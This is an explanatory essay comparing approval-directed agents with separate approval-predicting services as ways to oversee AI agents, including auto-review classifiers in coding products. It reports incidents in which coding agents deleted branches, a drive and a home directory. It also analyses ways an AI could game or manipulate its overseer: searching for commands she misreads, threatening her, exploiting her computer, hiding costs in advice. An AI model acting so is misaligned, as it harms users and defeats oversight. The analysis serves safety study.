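# Approval-directed agents compared with separate approval-predicting services

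## Predicted approval and two ways to use it

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task by taking its own actions, such as opening files, running commands and sending requests to other computers. The overseer is the person or group who is responsible for what the agent does and whose judgement of its actions should count. In the simplest arrangement, the overseer reviews every action beforehand and allows or forbids it. Approval prediction replaces some or all of those decisions with estimates. A model trained on earlier human judgements predicts how the overseer would rate an action, and the system acts on that prediction.

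Designers can build an estimate of human approval into a system in two ways. In 2014, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed the approval-directed agent, which uses the estimate to choose each of its actions. In a 2019 report, Eric Drexler, an engineer at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, described the approval-predicting service, a model of human approval that other components of the system consult.

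### Why designers predict approval

A busy agent makes more decisions than a person can review. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative count from OpenAI, where staff use the company's coding agent, Codex. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox, the walled-off part of the machine where the agent may work freely. The other 720 reached outside it, and each would have interrupted the user under manual approval. At twenty seconds per request, reviewing them would have taken four hours.

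Hardly anyone reads carefully through four hours of mostly harmless requests. Users of Claude Code, a rival coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That figure alone proves little, since most prompts probably concern routine commands that should be approved. The same announcement reports better evidence from a study of 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each coding session, the organisers replaced the text of one prompt with a plainly dangerous command. Testers refused it about 17% of the time early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. They had no files of their own at stake, and people who do might stay careful for longer. Anthropic was also arguing for its automated alternative. The exact percentages may not apply to ordinary work, but a fall of that size is hard to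 dismiss.

Permission prompts also lead people to turn them off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed. At OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizeable minority of users had pre-approved every command beginning with "python", which allows almost anything a program can do. Asking the overseer about everything can leave her with less control than asking only about the few actions that matter.

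Predicting the overseer's approval takes none of her time at the moment of decision. In *Approval directed agents*, a version of his proposal on the explanatory site Arbital, Christiano points out that the overseer need only take part in a hypothetical rating process, so one person can oversee many agents at once. As one source of knowledge for these predictions, Christiano considers examples that the overseer has rated herself. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, proposes using the enormous record of people's reactions to what others do, in news, novels, court records and advice columns, and would add hard cases from volunteers who try to fool the model.

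Christiano and Drexler both include recourse to the real overseer, which means passing a decision to her when the prediction is uncertain or the stakes are high. Christiano wants her to require the agent to consult her in some high-stakes cases even when it predicts her answer correctly, so that it will also consult her when it is wrong about what she wants. Drexler would have the system seek advice when its model predicts that people would care about an action but cannot predict whether they would approve.

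### What the overseer rates

Approval here means the rating an overseer would give a proposed action after considering it, as distinct from the value of what the action later causes. In Christiano's chess example, a player that goes by approval makes the moves its overseer thinks are good, which may not be the moves that win.

The overseer's rating of an action runs from 0 to 1. In the most convenient version of the scheme described on Arbital, the system asks a question-answering model how highly the overseer would rate each available action if she understood the situation and had a few hours to decide. The few hours are part of the definition, so a click on a permission prompt is a poor substitute for this judgement. A model trained only on hurried clicks would learn to predict those clicks instead of the overseer's considered rating.

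Rating an action requires less of the overseer than rating its results. She would have to evaluate the whole future that follows from an outcome to judge it fully. Christiano argues in Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction* that the overseer needs to know everything the system knows, but nothing more, to judge an action well enough to guide the system. For example, she can say whether deleting an old file today is reasonable even if neither she nor the system can find out whether a client will want it in three years.

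### The three rules

Here, *a* is an action the system could take and *o* is the outcome that follows. U(*o*) is the value of the outcome under some objective, and V(*a*) is the rating the overseer would give the action. The letters U and V are Christiano's. Both the outcome and the rating are uncertain to the system, so it uses an expected value, E, which is the average over the possibilities, weighted by probability.

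- Goal-directed agent: choose the action *a* whose outcome has the highest E[U(*o*)].
- Approval-directed agent: choose the action *a* with the highest E[V(*a*)].
- Approval-predicting service: for a described action *a* and its context, return E[V(*a*)] and stop.

A goal-directed agent has an objective and chooses actions by how well their expected outcomes serve it. This is the usual picture of an advanced AI system, and it worries Christiano because a capable system with a slightly wrong objective will pursue that objective effectively. An approval-directed agent also compares the available actions and takes the one with the best score, but the score is the overseer's rating of the action itself.

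The approval-predicting service returns a number for each action described to it, but it doesn't propose actions or carry them out. A second program, the querying component, has to describe the action, send it to the service and decide what to do with the number. This component may be a planner, an agent or a simple tool. The arrangement fits Drexler's wider model, comprehensive AI services (CAIS), in which advanced AI consists of many task-focused services and agents are optional products. He stresses that predictive models of approval "are not themselves rational agents".

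### A full disk

Suppose the overseer tells a system to free disk space on her computer. It can delete temporary files, move old projects to slower storage, delete the old projects, or ask her first. The figures below are invented for illustration.

| Action | Space freed | Expected rating, E[V(*a*)] |
|---|---|---|
| Delete temporary files | 40 GB | 0.90 |
| Archive old projects | 150 GB | 0.70 |
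| Delete old projects | 300 GB | 0.10 |
| Ask first | 0 GB | 0.80 |

The rating for archiving is an expected value. The system predicts a 0.75 probability that the overseer would be content and rate the action 0.9, and a 0.25 probability that she still opens those folders every week and would rate it 0.1. The expected rating is therefore 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. Deleting the projects gets 0.10 even though they may well be junk. Christiano advises the overseer to reward the action that was best given what the system knew, and a system that did not know whether she needed the projects had no good reason to delete them.

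A goal-directed agent whose only objective is to free gigabytes deletes the old projects, because that frees the most space, 300 GB. A more careful designer would make the objective subtract something for lost work. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that the overseer still needs the projects, and the objective counts their loss as equal to 5,000 GB. Deletion is then worth 300 − 0.1 × 5,000 = −200, so the agent archives the projects instead, which is worth 150. If the designer had set the loss at 1,000 GB, deletion would be worth 200 and the agent would delete the projects. A goal-directed agent can therefore avoid the destructive action, but this depends on whether the designer foresaw the loss and gave it the right value.

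The approval-directed agent deletes the temporary files because that action has the highest estimated rating, 0.90, although archiving would have freed nearly four times the space. If the disk is still too full, the agent estimates the ratings again. If the ratings of the three remaining actions are unchanged, asking the overseer now has the highest, 0.80, so the overseer hears about the old projects before anything happens to them.

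The same predictions can instead come from a service that a planner queries. The planner submits "delete old projects, no backup, owner not consulted" and gets back 0.10, without anything happening to the disk. It then chooses an action by its own rule. For example, it might discard every action that scores below a threshold and take whichever of the rest frees the most space. Whoever configures this planner determines its choice by setting the threshold, since with the same numbers from the service it deletes temporary files at 0.75 and archives the projects at 0.60. A planner could also ignore the answers or never send the query. If it submitted all four actions and took the one with the highest rating, it would do exactly what the approval-directed agent does here.

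Real agents have handled similar requests worse. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked an agent to remove old branches, which are parallel versions of a codebase. The agent listed the branches on the remote server and issued a command to delete those that matched a pattern, though the user may have meant only the local copies. In the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1433*, a user reports that Google's Antigravity coding tool erased an entire drive while trying to clear a project's cache.

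Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* describes a subtler failure. The developer Sebastien Guillemot had asked for a script to clear up the temporary files that agents leave behind. A Claude model tested whether the script would refuse to delete his home directory, and the test correctly marked that directory as dangerous to delete. The test's cleanup step then reused the same variable name and deleted the directory. Guillemot recovered most of the data. Unless the description made clear which directory the variable pointed to, an overseer who read "tidy up after the test" would have approved, and an accurate model would have predicted her approval. Drexler accepts this kind of limit. In his view, models of approval may miss consequences that nobody predicted, yet still evaluate well the consequences that an agent intends.

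### From 2014 to the products of 2026

Section 22.5 of Drexler's report cites Christiano's 2014 concept and proposes that general models of human approval could supply "strong priors" for approval-directed agents. A prior is the estimate one starts from before seeing evidence about the particular case. In the full-disk example, a general model would already reflect the fact that people resent losing work without warning. The agent would then need to learn from the overseer's ratings only what is particular to her, such as a habit of keeping unfinished drafts in the temporary folder. On this proposal, the approval model is a separate component that an approval-directed agent uses.

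Drexler also points to work that Christiano and others published in 2017, in which a learned model of a human observer's approval helped a system learn difficult tasks by reinforcement learning (trial and error against a score). That work used predicted approval to train the system, while the products of 2026 apply a judgement when the system is about to act. In April, OpenAI released Auto-review for Codex, in which a separate agent approves or denies requests to act outside the sandbox. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August. In this mode, a classifier checks actions before they run. Anthropic's engineers describe the classifier as "a substitute for a human approver".

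These reviewers are closer to Drexler's service than to Christiano's agent because one component does the work and another judges it. The match is loose, though, because each reviewer returns a verdict that the product enforces, whereas the service would return a rating. The reviewers also apply written security rules in addition to interpreting what the user wants, so only part of what they do is strictly approval prediction.

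The choice between the designs depends on two questions. The first is which design keeps the overseer's ends external, meaning that she sets the aims and can change them, and the system neither originates nor defends any of its own. If the owner of the full disk decides next month that old projects are expendable after all, or that nobody may touch them, nothing in the system should resist the change. The second is which failures each design inherits from the model that predicts her approval and from the process that searches for actions the model will score highly.

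## The case for agents that choose actions by predicted approval

In 2014 people thinking about AI safety mostly assumed that machines would be goal-directed and looked for ways to make their goals agreeable to people. In an essay on Arbital, Christiano questions whether a machine needs such a goal at all. He expects an approval-directed agent to be about as useful as a goal-directed one in most situations, easier to define, and less dangerous when its designer makes a mistake.

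### The ability bound

The claim that these agents would be useful is the hardest of these claims to believe. Christiano himself points out that the quality of the decisions is limited by whichever is less capable, the agent or the overseer. A grandmaster-strength chess program overseen by a weekend player will pass over a brilliant sacrifice that she would consider a blunder. A weak program with a brilliant overseer does no better, because it cannot predict which moves its overseer would approve of.

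The overseer could do the work herself, but Christiano argues that the agent saves her labour and that the overseer in the definition can be far more capable than the real one. Most of her ratings are hypothetical, so the definition can give her more time to consider each decision than would be practical, along with many assistants, powerful computers and even hindsight. This raises the limit set by the overseer's judgment but makes the agent's performance depend more on its ability to predict that judgment, since it must now predict the result of a long deliberation that never took place.

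The overseer can also rate much smaller steps, such as a chess program's choice of which line of play to explore next, rather than its moves. A weekend player can judge whether to check what happens after a capture, even if she could never keep track of ten thousand such lines. If the agent makes billions of these choices a second, each guided by the judgment she would reach if she thought carefully, Christiano expects the agent as a whole to be much smarter than she is. It may make decisions too subtle for her to understand, which he considers an advantage.

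His remaining reply is to improve the overseer step by step, as *Approval-directed bootstrapping* describes. A weak agent that thinks for a long time can oversee a slightly smarter one, which can then oversee one slightly smarter still. The process stops when the available technology, rather than the overseer, limits the agent.

Christiano defines the rating of an action as what the overseer would say if the system asked her about the action instead of taking it. Before answering, she may consult a copy of the agent. That copy also acts on her predicted ratings, and she may consult the agent again when giving those ratings, and so on without end. In practice, the system would ask her about a fraction of its proposed actions and train on her answers. The agent gives poor advice at first, but as it learns, she and the agent together judge actions better, which improves the later training data.

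*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes the result as a hierarchy of agents that makes the approvals of the human at the top more accurate. Christiano thinks the process requires only that simple overseers approve of moving to more powerful ones and recognise genuine improvements. The second condition is hard to meet, because an overseer who mistakes a more persuasive adviser for a wiser one will pass the mistake on to every later overseer.

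### Fewer decisions to get right in advance

The designer of a goal-directed agent has to choose its goal, and a capable agent with the wrong goal may never correct it. The designer may also make other choices permanent without noticing, such as the agent's starting beliefs, its attitude to tiny chances of enormous payoffs, or its decision theory, which is the rule that turns beliefs and values into a choice. Christiano calls this lock-in. When an approval-directed agent meets a situation that nobody foresaw, it does what the overseer would most approve of there, so the designer can leave the question open until it comes up. If the overseer approves, the agent can also look for and repair flaws in its own design, including its decision procedure. It would let the overseer choose the starting beliefs of later AI systems instead of trying to make them share its own.

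Oesterheld (2019) tested this claim formally in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, asking whose decision theory prevails when the agent and its overseer hold different ones. In his test case, Newcomb's problem, the agent can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open box containing $1,000. A predictor who is right 90% of the time has already put $1 million in the closed box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the agent to take both. Causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes, because the choice cannot change their contents and the open box adds $1,000. Evidential decision theory recommends taking only the closed box, because that choice is strong evidence that the box contains $1 million. Under this theory, the expected values are 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000 for the closed box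 alone and 0.1 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $101,000 for both.

Suppose the overseer holds evidential decision theory and the agent holds causal decision theory. If she scores the action alone, without looking in the boxes, she gives 900,000 for taking one box and 101,000 for taking both. The agent knows that its choice causes the score, so it takes one box, and her theory determines the choice. If she instead waits and counts the money, the score depends on what is in the boxes. The agent then reasons that taking both will add $1,000 to the count whatever the predictor did, so it follows its own theory and takes both. Oesterheld proves the general result for single decisions by an agent that already has a model of the world.

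Christiano's claim therefore holds only if the overseer rates the action before she sees the results. She can then make less use of the hindsight he offers her as a resource, at least if hindsight means having watched what happened. Oesterheld adds that ratings formed without the results are less accurate and may slow the agent's learning. Designers of later training methods such as *MONA* (2025) also had to weigh these drawbacks.

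The designer doesn't need to write a special rule about correction or shutdown either. An overseer might firmly tell an agent to turn itself off when the agent calculates that it could serve her better by continuing. Christiano writes in his Arbital essay on abstract approval-direction that the agent shuts down if she rates shutting down highly. She might make exceptions for emergencies, but she would base them on what the agent actually knows. He concedes that this doesn't explain how a reasoner should recognise that its own reasoning may be faulty. The approval-directed agent is cautious because the overseer is, so she has to deal with the problem of responsible self-doubt.

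### Errors that produce poor work

Christiano's other main claim is that a designer's mistake would be easier to notice in an approval-directed agent than in a goal-directed one. He imagines an overseer so apathetic that she evaluates proposed actions only superficially. In his view, the resulting agent would do slack work rather than energetically pursue a distorted version of her values, and she would soon notice unless she had approved of actions that hid the problem. A goal-directed agent with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the error, because its designer would change the goal if they discovered it.

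He expects other mistakes to be similarly mild. If the agent is cleverer than the designer thought, it cannot use all its intelligence to devise excellent plans, but the designer can fix that by trial and error. If the agent misunderstands what the overseer likes, it will probably do little of use, and consulting the overseer guards against deeper misunderstandings.

Christiano later extended this argument to what he called act-based agents: approval-directed agents, agents that do what the user would tell them to do, and agents that act on the user's short-term preferences. Such an agent needs only the vaguest understanding of people to predict that they don't approve of being killed. He thinks a wide range of behaviour around the ideal is good enough, including asking the user what to do and not manipulating her. An agent that starts anywhere in that range will keep receiving corrections,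 which bring it closer to what she wants. The drawback is that act-based agents have only as much foresight as their users.

Ryan Carey, another participant in the early discussions, pointed out that this argument works for actions people ordinarily take, because small errors about them do little harm. But an agent that searches widely for the highest predicted rating may choose an extraordinary action for which the prediction is badly wrong. In the example of the apathetic overseer, Christiano supposes that her carelessness makes the agent lazy, which is plausible if the agent chooses among a few familiar options. With millions of options, some harmful ones will have descriptions that satisfy a careless reader, and the agent would take one of those if it scored highest.

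### Three ways to define approval

All of this assumes that a designer can specify the overseer's approval in a program. Christiano considers three kinds of predictive machinery, from most to least convenient.

With the question-answering model described earlier, the designer can change the overseer by rewording the question, for example by asking what a panel of ten people would say after a week. Christiano warns against making the imagined deliberation too long, because someone who thought for an extremely long time might come to care less about the real world or become convinced that she was living in a simulation. Thinking for a few hours at her own desk is close enough to real life to avoid most of these problems.

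A much less convenient system could judge only exact mathematical statements of the form "algorithm A returns output *y* on input *x*". The designer would then have to write out the overseer and her process of reflection as an algorithm. Christiano has attempted such definitions and is hesitant about them, but he finds it promising that any progress is possible in so extreme a case. He expects real systems to share some human concepts and lack others.

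The system might instead only be able to learn from examples. In that case, the agent keeps a probabilistic model of two series, its observations and the overseer's approvals. At each step *T*, it takes the action *a* with the highest expected value of approval*T*(*a*), then records its next observation. The overseer can at any time rate any action at any step, including actions the agent did not take. The agent then updates its model.

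A clever enough agent will eventually learn that approval*T*(*a*) means whatever the overseer later types in. This would be alarming in AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal reward-seeking agent, which would try to control what she types to get more reward. Christiano says that his agent makes no effort to manipulate her entries, because it only predicts how she will rate each action it could take now and picks the one with the highest predicted rating. He also notes that her future entries depend partly on what the agent does now, so its predictions depend on how it expects itself to act. He would not use the method where the stakes are high. Somebody else might gain access and enter false ratings, for instance, and the agent might start to act on those entries as soon as it expected them.

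Christiano nevertheless came to prefer learning from examples, because people could build it with existing techniques. It also requires the overseer to do some of the thinking that the other definitions leave hypothetical, because someone has to provide the training examples. For these, he suggests interactions of about a week between people and existing AI systems. He says it is a big open question whether a week leaves the overseer well enough informed to judge a more capable agent's proposals.

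### The bridge

The overseer needs a sensible way to rate actions, however the designer defines approval. The obvious rule of giving the best action 1 and every other action 0 can go wrong, as Christiano's bridge example shows. An agent is deciding whether to drive across a bridge. It assigns a 1% chance to the bridge collapsing, and it believes that the overseer knows for certain whether the bridge is sound.

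If the bridge is sound, crossing is best, so the agent predicts that she will rate crossing 1 and a detour 0. If the bridge is about to collapse, it predicts the opposite ratings. The expected rating for crossing is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99, while the detour gets 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01. The agent therefore drives onto the bridge, accepting a one in a hundred chance of disaster to save a few minutes. It has predicted her ratings accurately, but they record only which action was best, so a needless detour gets the same 0 as driving onto a bridge that collapses.

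One remedy is for her ratings to reflect how good or bad each result would be. Suppose she rates the detour 0.995 in either case, subtracting a tiny penalty for lost time, and leaves the other ratings unchanged.

| Rule and action | Rating if the bridge is sound (99%) | Rating if it will collapse (1%) | Expected rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best action only: cross | 1 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Best action only: detour | 0 | 1 | 0.01 |
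| Graded: cross | 1 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Graded: detour | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.995 |

The agent now takes the detour. It would still cross a bridge with a 0.2% chance of collapse, because the expected rating of 0.998 is higher than the detour's 0.995. It switches to the detour when the chance of collapse exceeds 0.5%, so by choosing 0.995 the overseer has set how much risk is worth taking to save the time. The designer of the goal-directed disk cleaner had to make a similar decision about how much weight to give lost files. Approval-direction still requires such decisions, but the overseer makes them and can do so case by case.

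Christiano's other remedy, the rule from the full-disk example, is to rate the action by what the agent knew when it chose. Crossing then gets a high rating only if the agent knew the bridge was safe. An agent with a 1% doubt expects a low rating for crossing, even if the bridge would have held, so it takes the detour. This is harder for the overseer, who must understand what the agent was thinking and which possibilities it had considered. Christiano would probably have her use both.

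### Approval for the agent's own reasoning

To predict what the overseer will rate highly, even a well-rated agent must decide which facts to look up and which calculations to run. If it makes those decisions by asking what will lead it to a highly rated action, it is internally pursuing the goal of a high rating. Suppose the overseer misreads a certain kind of command and rates it 0.95 when she would be horrified to see it run. An agent with that internal goal has a reason to look for such commands.

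Christiano's answer is an internally approval-directed agent, which also chooses its internal steps by approval. The agent runs a calculation because the overseer would approve of running it. She would not approve of a search for commands that she tends to misread, so the agent never starts one. If an action wins her reported approval because she misunderstands it, that is not what he calls "approval for approved reasons". He thinks an internally approval-directed agent may serve her better than one that maximises her approval.

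Christiano later stated the choice more exactly. The designer could have every internal decision serve to increase V(*a*), the overseer's rating of the final action, or she could give each internal decision *i* its own rating function, V*i*, which scores the step itself. He prefers separate ratings wherever they are feasible. The alternative does not worry him much, because an error in the agent's internal notion of a goal would be a serious problem only if it caused irreversible trouble while the agent was choosing a single action. But he observes that backpropagation, the standard method of adjusting a neural network according to its output, gives only a rough guide to whether an internal step was good. If the guide is too rough, the internal steps will end up serving the final rating, even if the designer intended otherwise.

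This approach seems to lead to a regress, because to work out whether the overseer approves of a step, the agent has to take further steps, which would need her approval too. Christiano replies that at the lowest level a program moves data because that is its next instruction, and that this is equally true of a goal-directed agent. Approval comes in when someone selects or improves the routines. For example, he had written a function that used a crude rule to choose between two optimisation methods. He could instead have labelled some cases "use method A" or "use method B" and trained a model to predict his label, with the program asking him whenever the model's confidence was low.

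In 2014 he doubted that anyone could get an approval-directed agent by searching through candidate agents and selecting those that behaved well, without understanding how they worked. He wrote that agents that maximise reported approval in tests need not do so elsewhere. He later changed his mind and thought that powerful searches of this kind, or gradient descent, could probably produce approval-directed agents. Developers train today's large models by gradient descent, so the proposal's relevance to them depends on the later view. Step-by-step approval of an agent's reasoning is harder to combine with these methods, because the developer does not choose the steps.

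### A proposer and a challenger

In *Concrete approval-directed agents*, Christiano turns the proposal into a procedure and stresses that someone could already write it as code. One learning algorithm, A, proposes actions, and another, B, can challenge them.

1. The system asks A for an action. With 99% probability it takes the action and moves on.
2. With 1% probability it first shows the action to B. If B lets it pass, the system takes the action and B scores 0.
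3. If B challenges, the system holds the action back and asks the overseer to judge. She can start up further approval-directed agents to help her find and weigh faults in the proposal.
4. She gives A a score of +1 or −1 according to whether the action seems good, and B a score of +1 or −1 according to whether the challenge was appropriate.
5. The system asks A for a new action.

If the overseer will uphold a challenge with probability *p*, challenging has an expected score of *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1, while letting the action pass scores 0. Under these scores, B should challenge whenever it thinks the overseer is more likely than not to uphold it.

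Of 10,000 actions, about 9,900 go ahead without any check. Christiano designed the procedure for training, and it would be useless as a security check. Both algorithms learn only from the cases that receive a score, so each chooses as if a score were coming. If training has worked, A proposes an action that the overseer would approve if she examined it, even though she will almost certainly never see it. A stricter version, in which every action goes to B, applies to the assistants that help her evaluate actions. Each of A's scores covers a single action. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) notes that such approval is a single-step reward, which suits a myopic agent, one that gives no weight to rewards from later steps.

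Christiano would call the approach a success if an approval-directed agent could do any task that people can automate, without needing many more resources and in a way that the overseer is happy with. One of the three hopes on which this rests is that the AI will be nearly as good at explaining its choices as at making them, which he calls explicability. He admits that this is hard to achieve. Training a drone on whether it flies well is much easier than training it to explain why a particular motor movement was right.

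The next hope is efficacy, that with help from other agents, the overseer can evaluate a proposal as if she were as smart as they are. The last is soundness, that A cannot learn to produce useless or harmful actions that are immune to criticism. The overseer can test for soundness by running the procedure and correcting the attacks she finds, but this doesn't help with attacks that would do unacceptable damage by succeeding even once.

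If A deceives her, B or another assistant can offer a rebuttal. But she may never consult B if A's message threatens her, or exploits a flaw in her computer so that it registers approval by itself. Christiano says it is unclear how well the scheme would resist such attacks once the AI systems are much more intelligent than their users.

An earlier version of the scheme had a further safeguard, in which the overseer would pass anything from A or B through a slightly less intelligent filter before reading it. Christiano dropped the filter when he realised that A and B might implicitly communicate with it, so its limited intelligence guaranteed nothing. He said this might be a bad omen of surprises to come.

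### Christiano's worries and the early objections

Christiano's original essay lists three big concerns. The first is whether an approval-directed agent can be as useful as a goal-directed one without an extremely powerful overseer. The second is whether a designer can define approval by examples alone or needs a vocabulary that she and the machine already share. He is cautiously optimistic about both. The third, which he considers probably the most important, is whether anyone can realistically build an intelligent approval-directed agent without introducing goal-directed behaviour inside it. He guesses that this will depend on how AI develops.

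Early critics focused on the third concern. To predict what a person will approve of after hours of thought, a machine has to predict how she plans. Jessica Taylor, paraphrasing Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that a practical predictor could not do this by simulating her physically, because that would take far too much computation. It would more likely infer her goal and then make its own plan for achieving it. A predictor that was good at planning but mediocre at inferring goals might do well throughout training and then occasionally return a plan for the wrong goal. On this view, a designer needs to understand planning to build a safe predictor, just as they would to build a goal-directed agent.

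One participant answered that a program can learn to predict the weather without built-in weather-predicting abilities, and could learn to predict planners in the same way. Taylor accepted that a program might learn to plan without anyone understanding how, and this worried her because the designer would then be running a capable planner without being able to follow its reasoning.

Christiano agreed with most of the critics' premises. He thought that a predictor of intelligent behaviour would contain something that reasons about consequences, and that building one could lead to disaster as easily as building any other advanced AI. He disagreed about what researchers should do next. An agent that defers to people can start with a poor decision theory and improve it, whereas a goal-directed agent needs the right one from the start because it will keep the one it has. This is a good reason not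 to wait for a complete theory of rational choice before building anything. But it does little to show that the planner inside the predictor is safe, and the occasional wrong plan that Taylor described remains possible.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, also of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubted that rough predictions of approval would be as harmless as Christiano supposed. He argued that a predictor might infer that people approve of whatever maximises expected utility, use a slightly wrong definition of utility, and recommend something irreversible. Christiano replied that any human would find this a comically bad prediction. He conceded that the mistake may be obvious to people only because they are humans predicting other humans. How soon a machine learns to recognise the same mistake is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between familiar and strange requests.

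A simpler complaint is that an approval-directed agent still looks for the action with the highest score. Issa Rice's *Possibility of act-based agents* collects this objection and Christiano's replies. Besides internal approval-direction, Christiano relies on the agent searching over single actions. To trick the overseer through a series of actions, it would have to find a series in which she approved of each one. Rice notes that the strength of this reply depends on what counts as one action, since Christiano sometimes treats something as broad as "help me stay in control" as a single choice. An agent attempting a long deception would have to win the overseer's approval many times if she rates each file operation separately, but only once if she rates "reorganise the company's records" as a single action.

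## The case for a separate service that predicts approval

Drexler's proposed service never chooses an action, so its task doesn't require searching for the one with the highest score. He argues that developers could build such a predictor before powerful general agents, or instead of them. He thinks it could be extremely capable without being dangerous, and that planners and agents would be safer if they consulted it.

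### Training on people's opinions of each other

The idea for the training data comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. In a 2015 interview with Quanta Magazine, *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer*, he points out that books, films and the web contain an enormous amount of information about what people do and what others think of it, including "who wins medals, who goes to jail, and why". Drexler also cites Russell's broader remark that nearly all writing is about someone's actions and other people's opinions of them.

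Russell wanted to build human values into the machine that acts. He imagined a domestic robot that finds the fridge empty and the children hungry, and cooks the cat. To avoid such mistakes, he said, the robot has to share a good cross-section of human values. Drexler would use the same data about human values to train a separate model, which the robot's planner could consult before acting.

Text and video record reactions to millions of person-years of conduct, and fiction adds conduct that has never occurred. Some gaps will remain, because a machine may consider actions that nobody has written about. Volunteers in the contest look for these gaps by trying to "fool the AI". A participant might describe a care robot that lowers a patient's reported pain by keeping her asleep all month. If the model predicts approval because the pain score fell, the developers add the case to the training data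 with the correct answer.

Hindsight is a harder problem. News reports and court records mostly cover actions whose results are already known. A driver who runs a red light and hits nobody seldom appears in either. Approval, as defined here, is a judgement of a proposed action, but a model trained on these records may learn to predict how people judge results instead. The volunteers' invented cases would also help with this, as long as people rate each action without being told how it turned out.

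### A description in, a prediction out

Drexler gave his plainest account of the service in a 2018 talk. Given a description of a situation or an action, the model predicts whether people would care about it. If they would, the model also predicts whether they would widely agree that it was good, widely agree that it was bad, or strongly disagree with each other.

Drexler's version is more informative than a single expected rating. Imagine that ten people rate a proposal to play music in their shared office. The average is 0.5 if all ten give it 0.5, and also if five give it 0.9 and five give it 0.1, but in the second case the music will cause a quarrel. A planner that receives only the average cannot distinguish the two cases, whereas Drexler's version would report mixed opinion in the second.

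The prediction concerns people in general. A particular overseer may have unusual views, and somebody has to decide whose approval counts.

### Why a predictor need not be an agent

Drexler models this kind of service on machine translation. A translation program receives text in one language, returns it in another, and stops. Knowledge of chemistry would help it translate a chemistry textbook, and knowledge of human motives would help it translate a novel. Drexler argues that even a translator with superhuman knowledge of such subjects would still only turn one string of characters into another. An approval predictor has the same form, since each query is a separate task that has limited time and computing power and ends when the predictor returns its answer.

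In the talk, Drexler concedes that "agent" has no sharp definition. He is inclined to use the word for a system that plans, interacts with the world, and is best understood as directed toward goals. By that standard, a translation system is not an agent, however extensive its knowledge, but a self-driving car is, and he has no objection to building one.

Drexler argues that stronger optimisation for a bounded task constrains a system, whereas people who worry about advanced AI often assume that it makes a system more dangerous. If developers select predictors for accurate answers and low computing use, a predictor that put effort into gaining influence or acquiring more computers would lose to one that simply answered the question. He also appeals to the orthogonality thesis, philosopher Nick Bostrom's claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. Drexler points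 out that this allows a very intelligent machine to have a modest task, though writers usually cite the thesis as a warning that such a machine need not have good goals.

This is a good argument that capable predictors without long-term aims are possible and that ordinary development pressures favour them, but it doesn't guarantee that every accurate predictor will lack such aims. Jessica Taylor's worry about approval-directed agents also applies here, because a model that predicts the conclusions of thoughtful people may contain a capable planner. The pressure to save computation would not remove a planner that made the predictions more accurate. Drexler can reply that the service has no way to carry out a plan, but critics answer that a predictor combined with a search amounts to an agent.

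### Training first, then use

Drexler would also separate the development of the model from its use. The developers collect human judgements, train a model, test it and release a fixed version. That version answers queries without learning from them. Meanwhile the developers gather experience from many users, train a replacement and test it before releasing it. *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (Drexler, 2019), a set of workshop slides, lists this separation among the features of AI services that developers can use for safety.

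The separation is meant to protect the model from what Drexler calls "perverse feedback loops involving self-modification". A service that keeps learning while people use it might slightly overestimate how willing users are to let an agent delete old files without asking. Agents would then delete files, and most users wouldn't notice. The service would count the lack of complaints as approval and raise its estimate, so agents would delete more. In a fixed model, the original error stays the same size, and testers can look for it.

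The version of Christiano's agent that learns from examples is more exposed to this, because it updates its model whenever the overseer enters a rating. But Drexler's scheme still has a slower feedback loop. He wants developers to learn from large deployments, and that data will include people's reactions to agents guided by the previous version. If users have stopped noticing the deletions, the next version may learn that users approve of them. The developers can at least inspect the data and compare the two versions before anyone relies on the new one. How much protection this gives depends on whether they do so and how often they retrain.

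### Advice that gains nothing from persuasion

A fixed model can still be manipulative if its developers trained it to get its way. Section 25 of Drexler's report discusses this danger in systems that give advice. If developers optimise advice for the results it produces, they also optimise it for acceptance, because advice that the client rejects produces no results. Drexler instead proposes optimising advice for the results that would follow if the client accepted it.

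Suppose a building manager asks an advisory system how to cut her electricity bill. Replacing the cooling system would save the most, but she may refuse if she hears how disruptive the work will be.

| Advice | Yearly saving if she accepts | Chance that she accepts | Expected saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| New cooling system, disruption explained | $100,000 | 50% | $50,000 |
| New cooling system, disruption hidden | $100,000 | 90% | $90,000 |
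| New lighting | $60,000 | 90% | $54,000 |

A system that maximises the expected saving hides the disruption. If a rule prevented that, the system would recommend the lighting, which is a poorer investment but one she is more likely to accept. Drexler's criterion scores each proposal only by how much it would save if she accepted it, so a system using that criterion recommends the new cooling system, and hiding the disruption would not raise the score.

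Explaining the disruption doesn't raise the system's score either, since the advice scores $100,000 with or without the explanation. Drexler therefore wants such systems to present several options with their expected costs, benefits and risks, and developers would have to check those estimates. He adds that avoiding harmful options depends on the quality of the options and how well they are assessed, and refers to approval models at this point.

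His argument assumes that the value of accepted advice does not depend on how likely the client is to accept it. This assumption can fail when the wording affects which clients accept. A system could raise its average score by wording the advice so that only managers with ideal buildings would follow it. Developers could prevent this by scoring each piece of advice for the client who asked, as though she had followed it.

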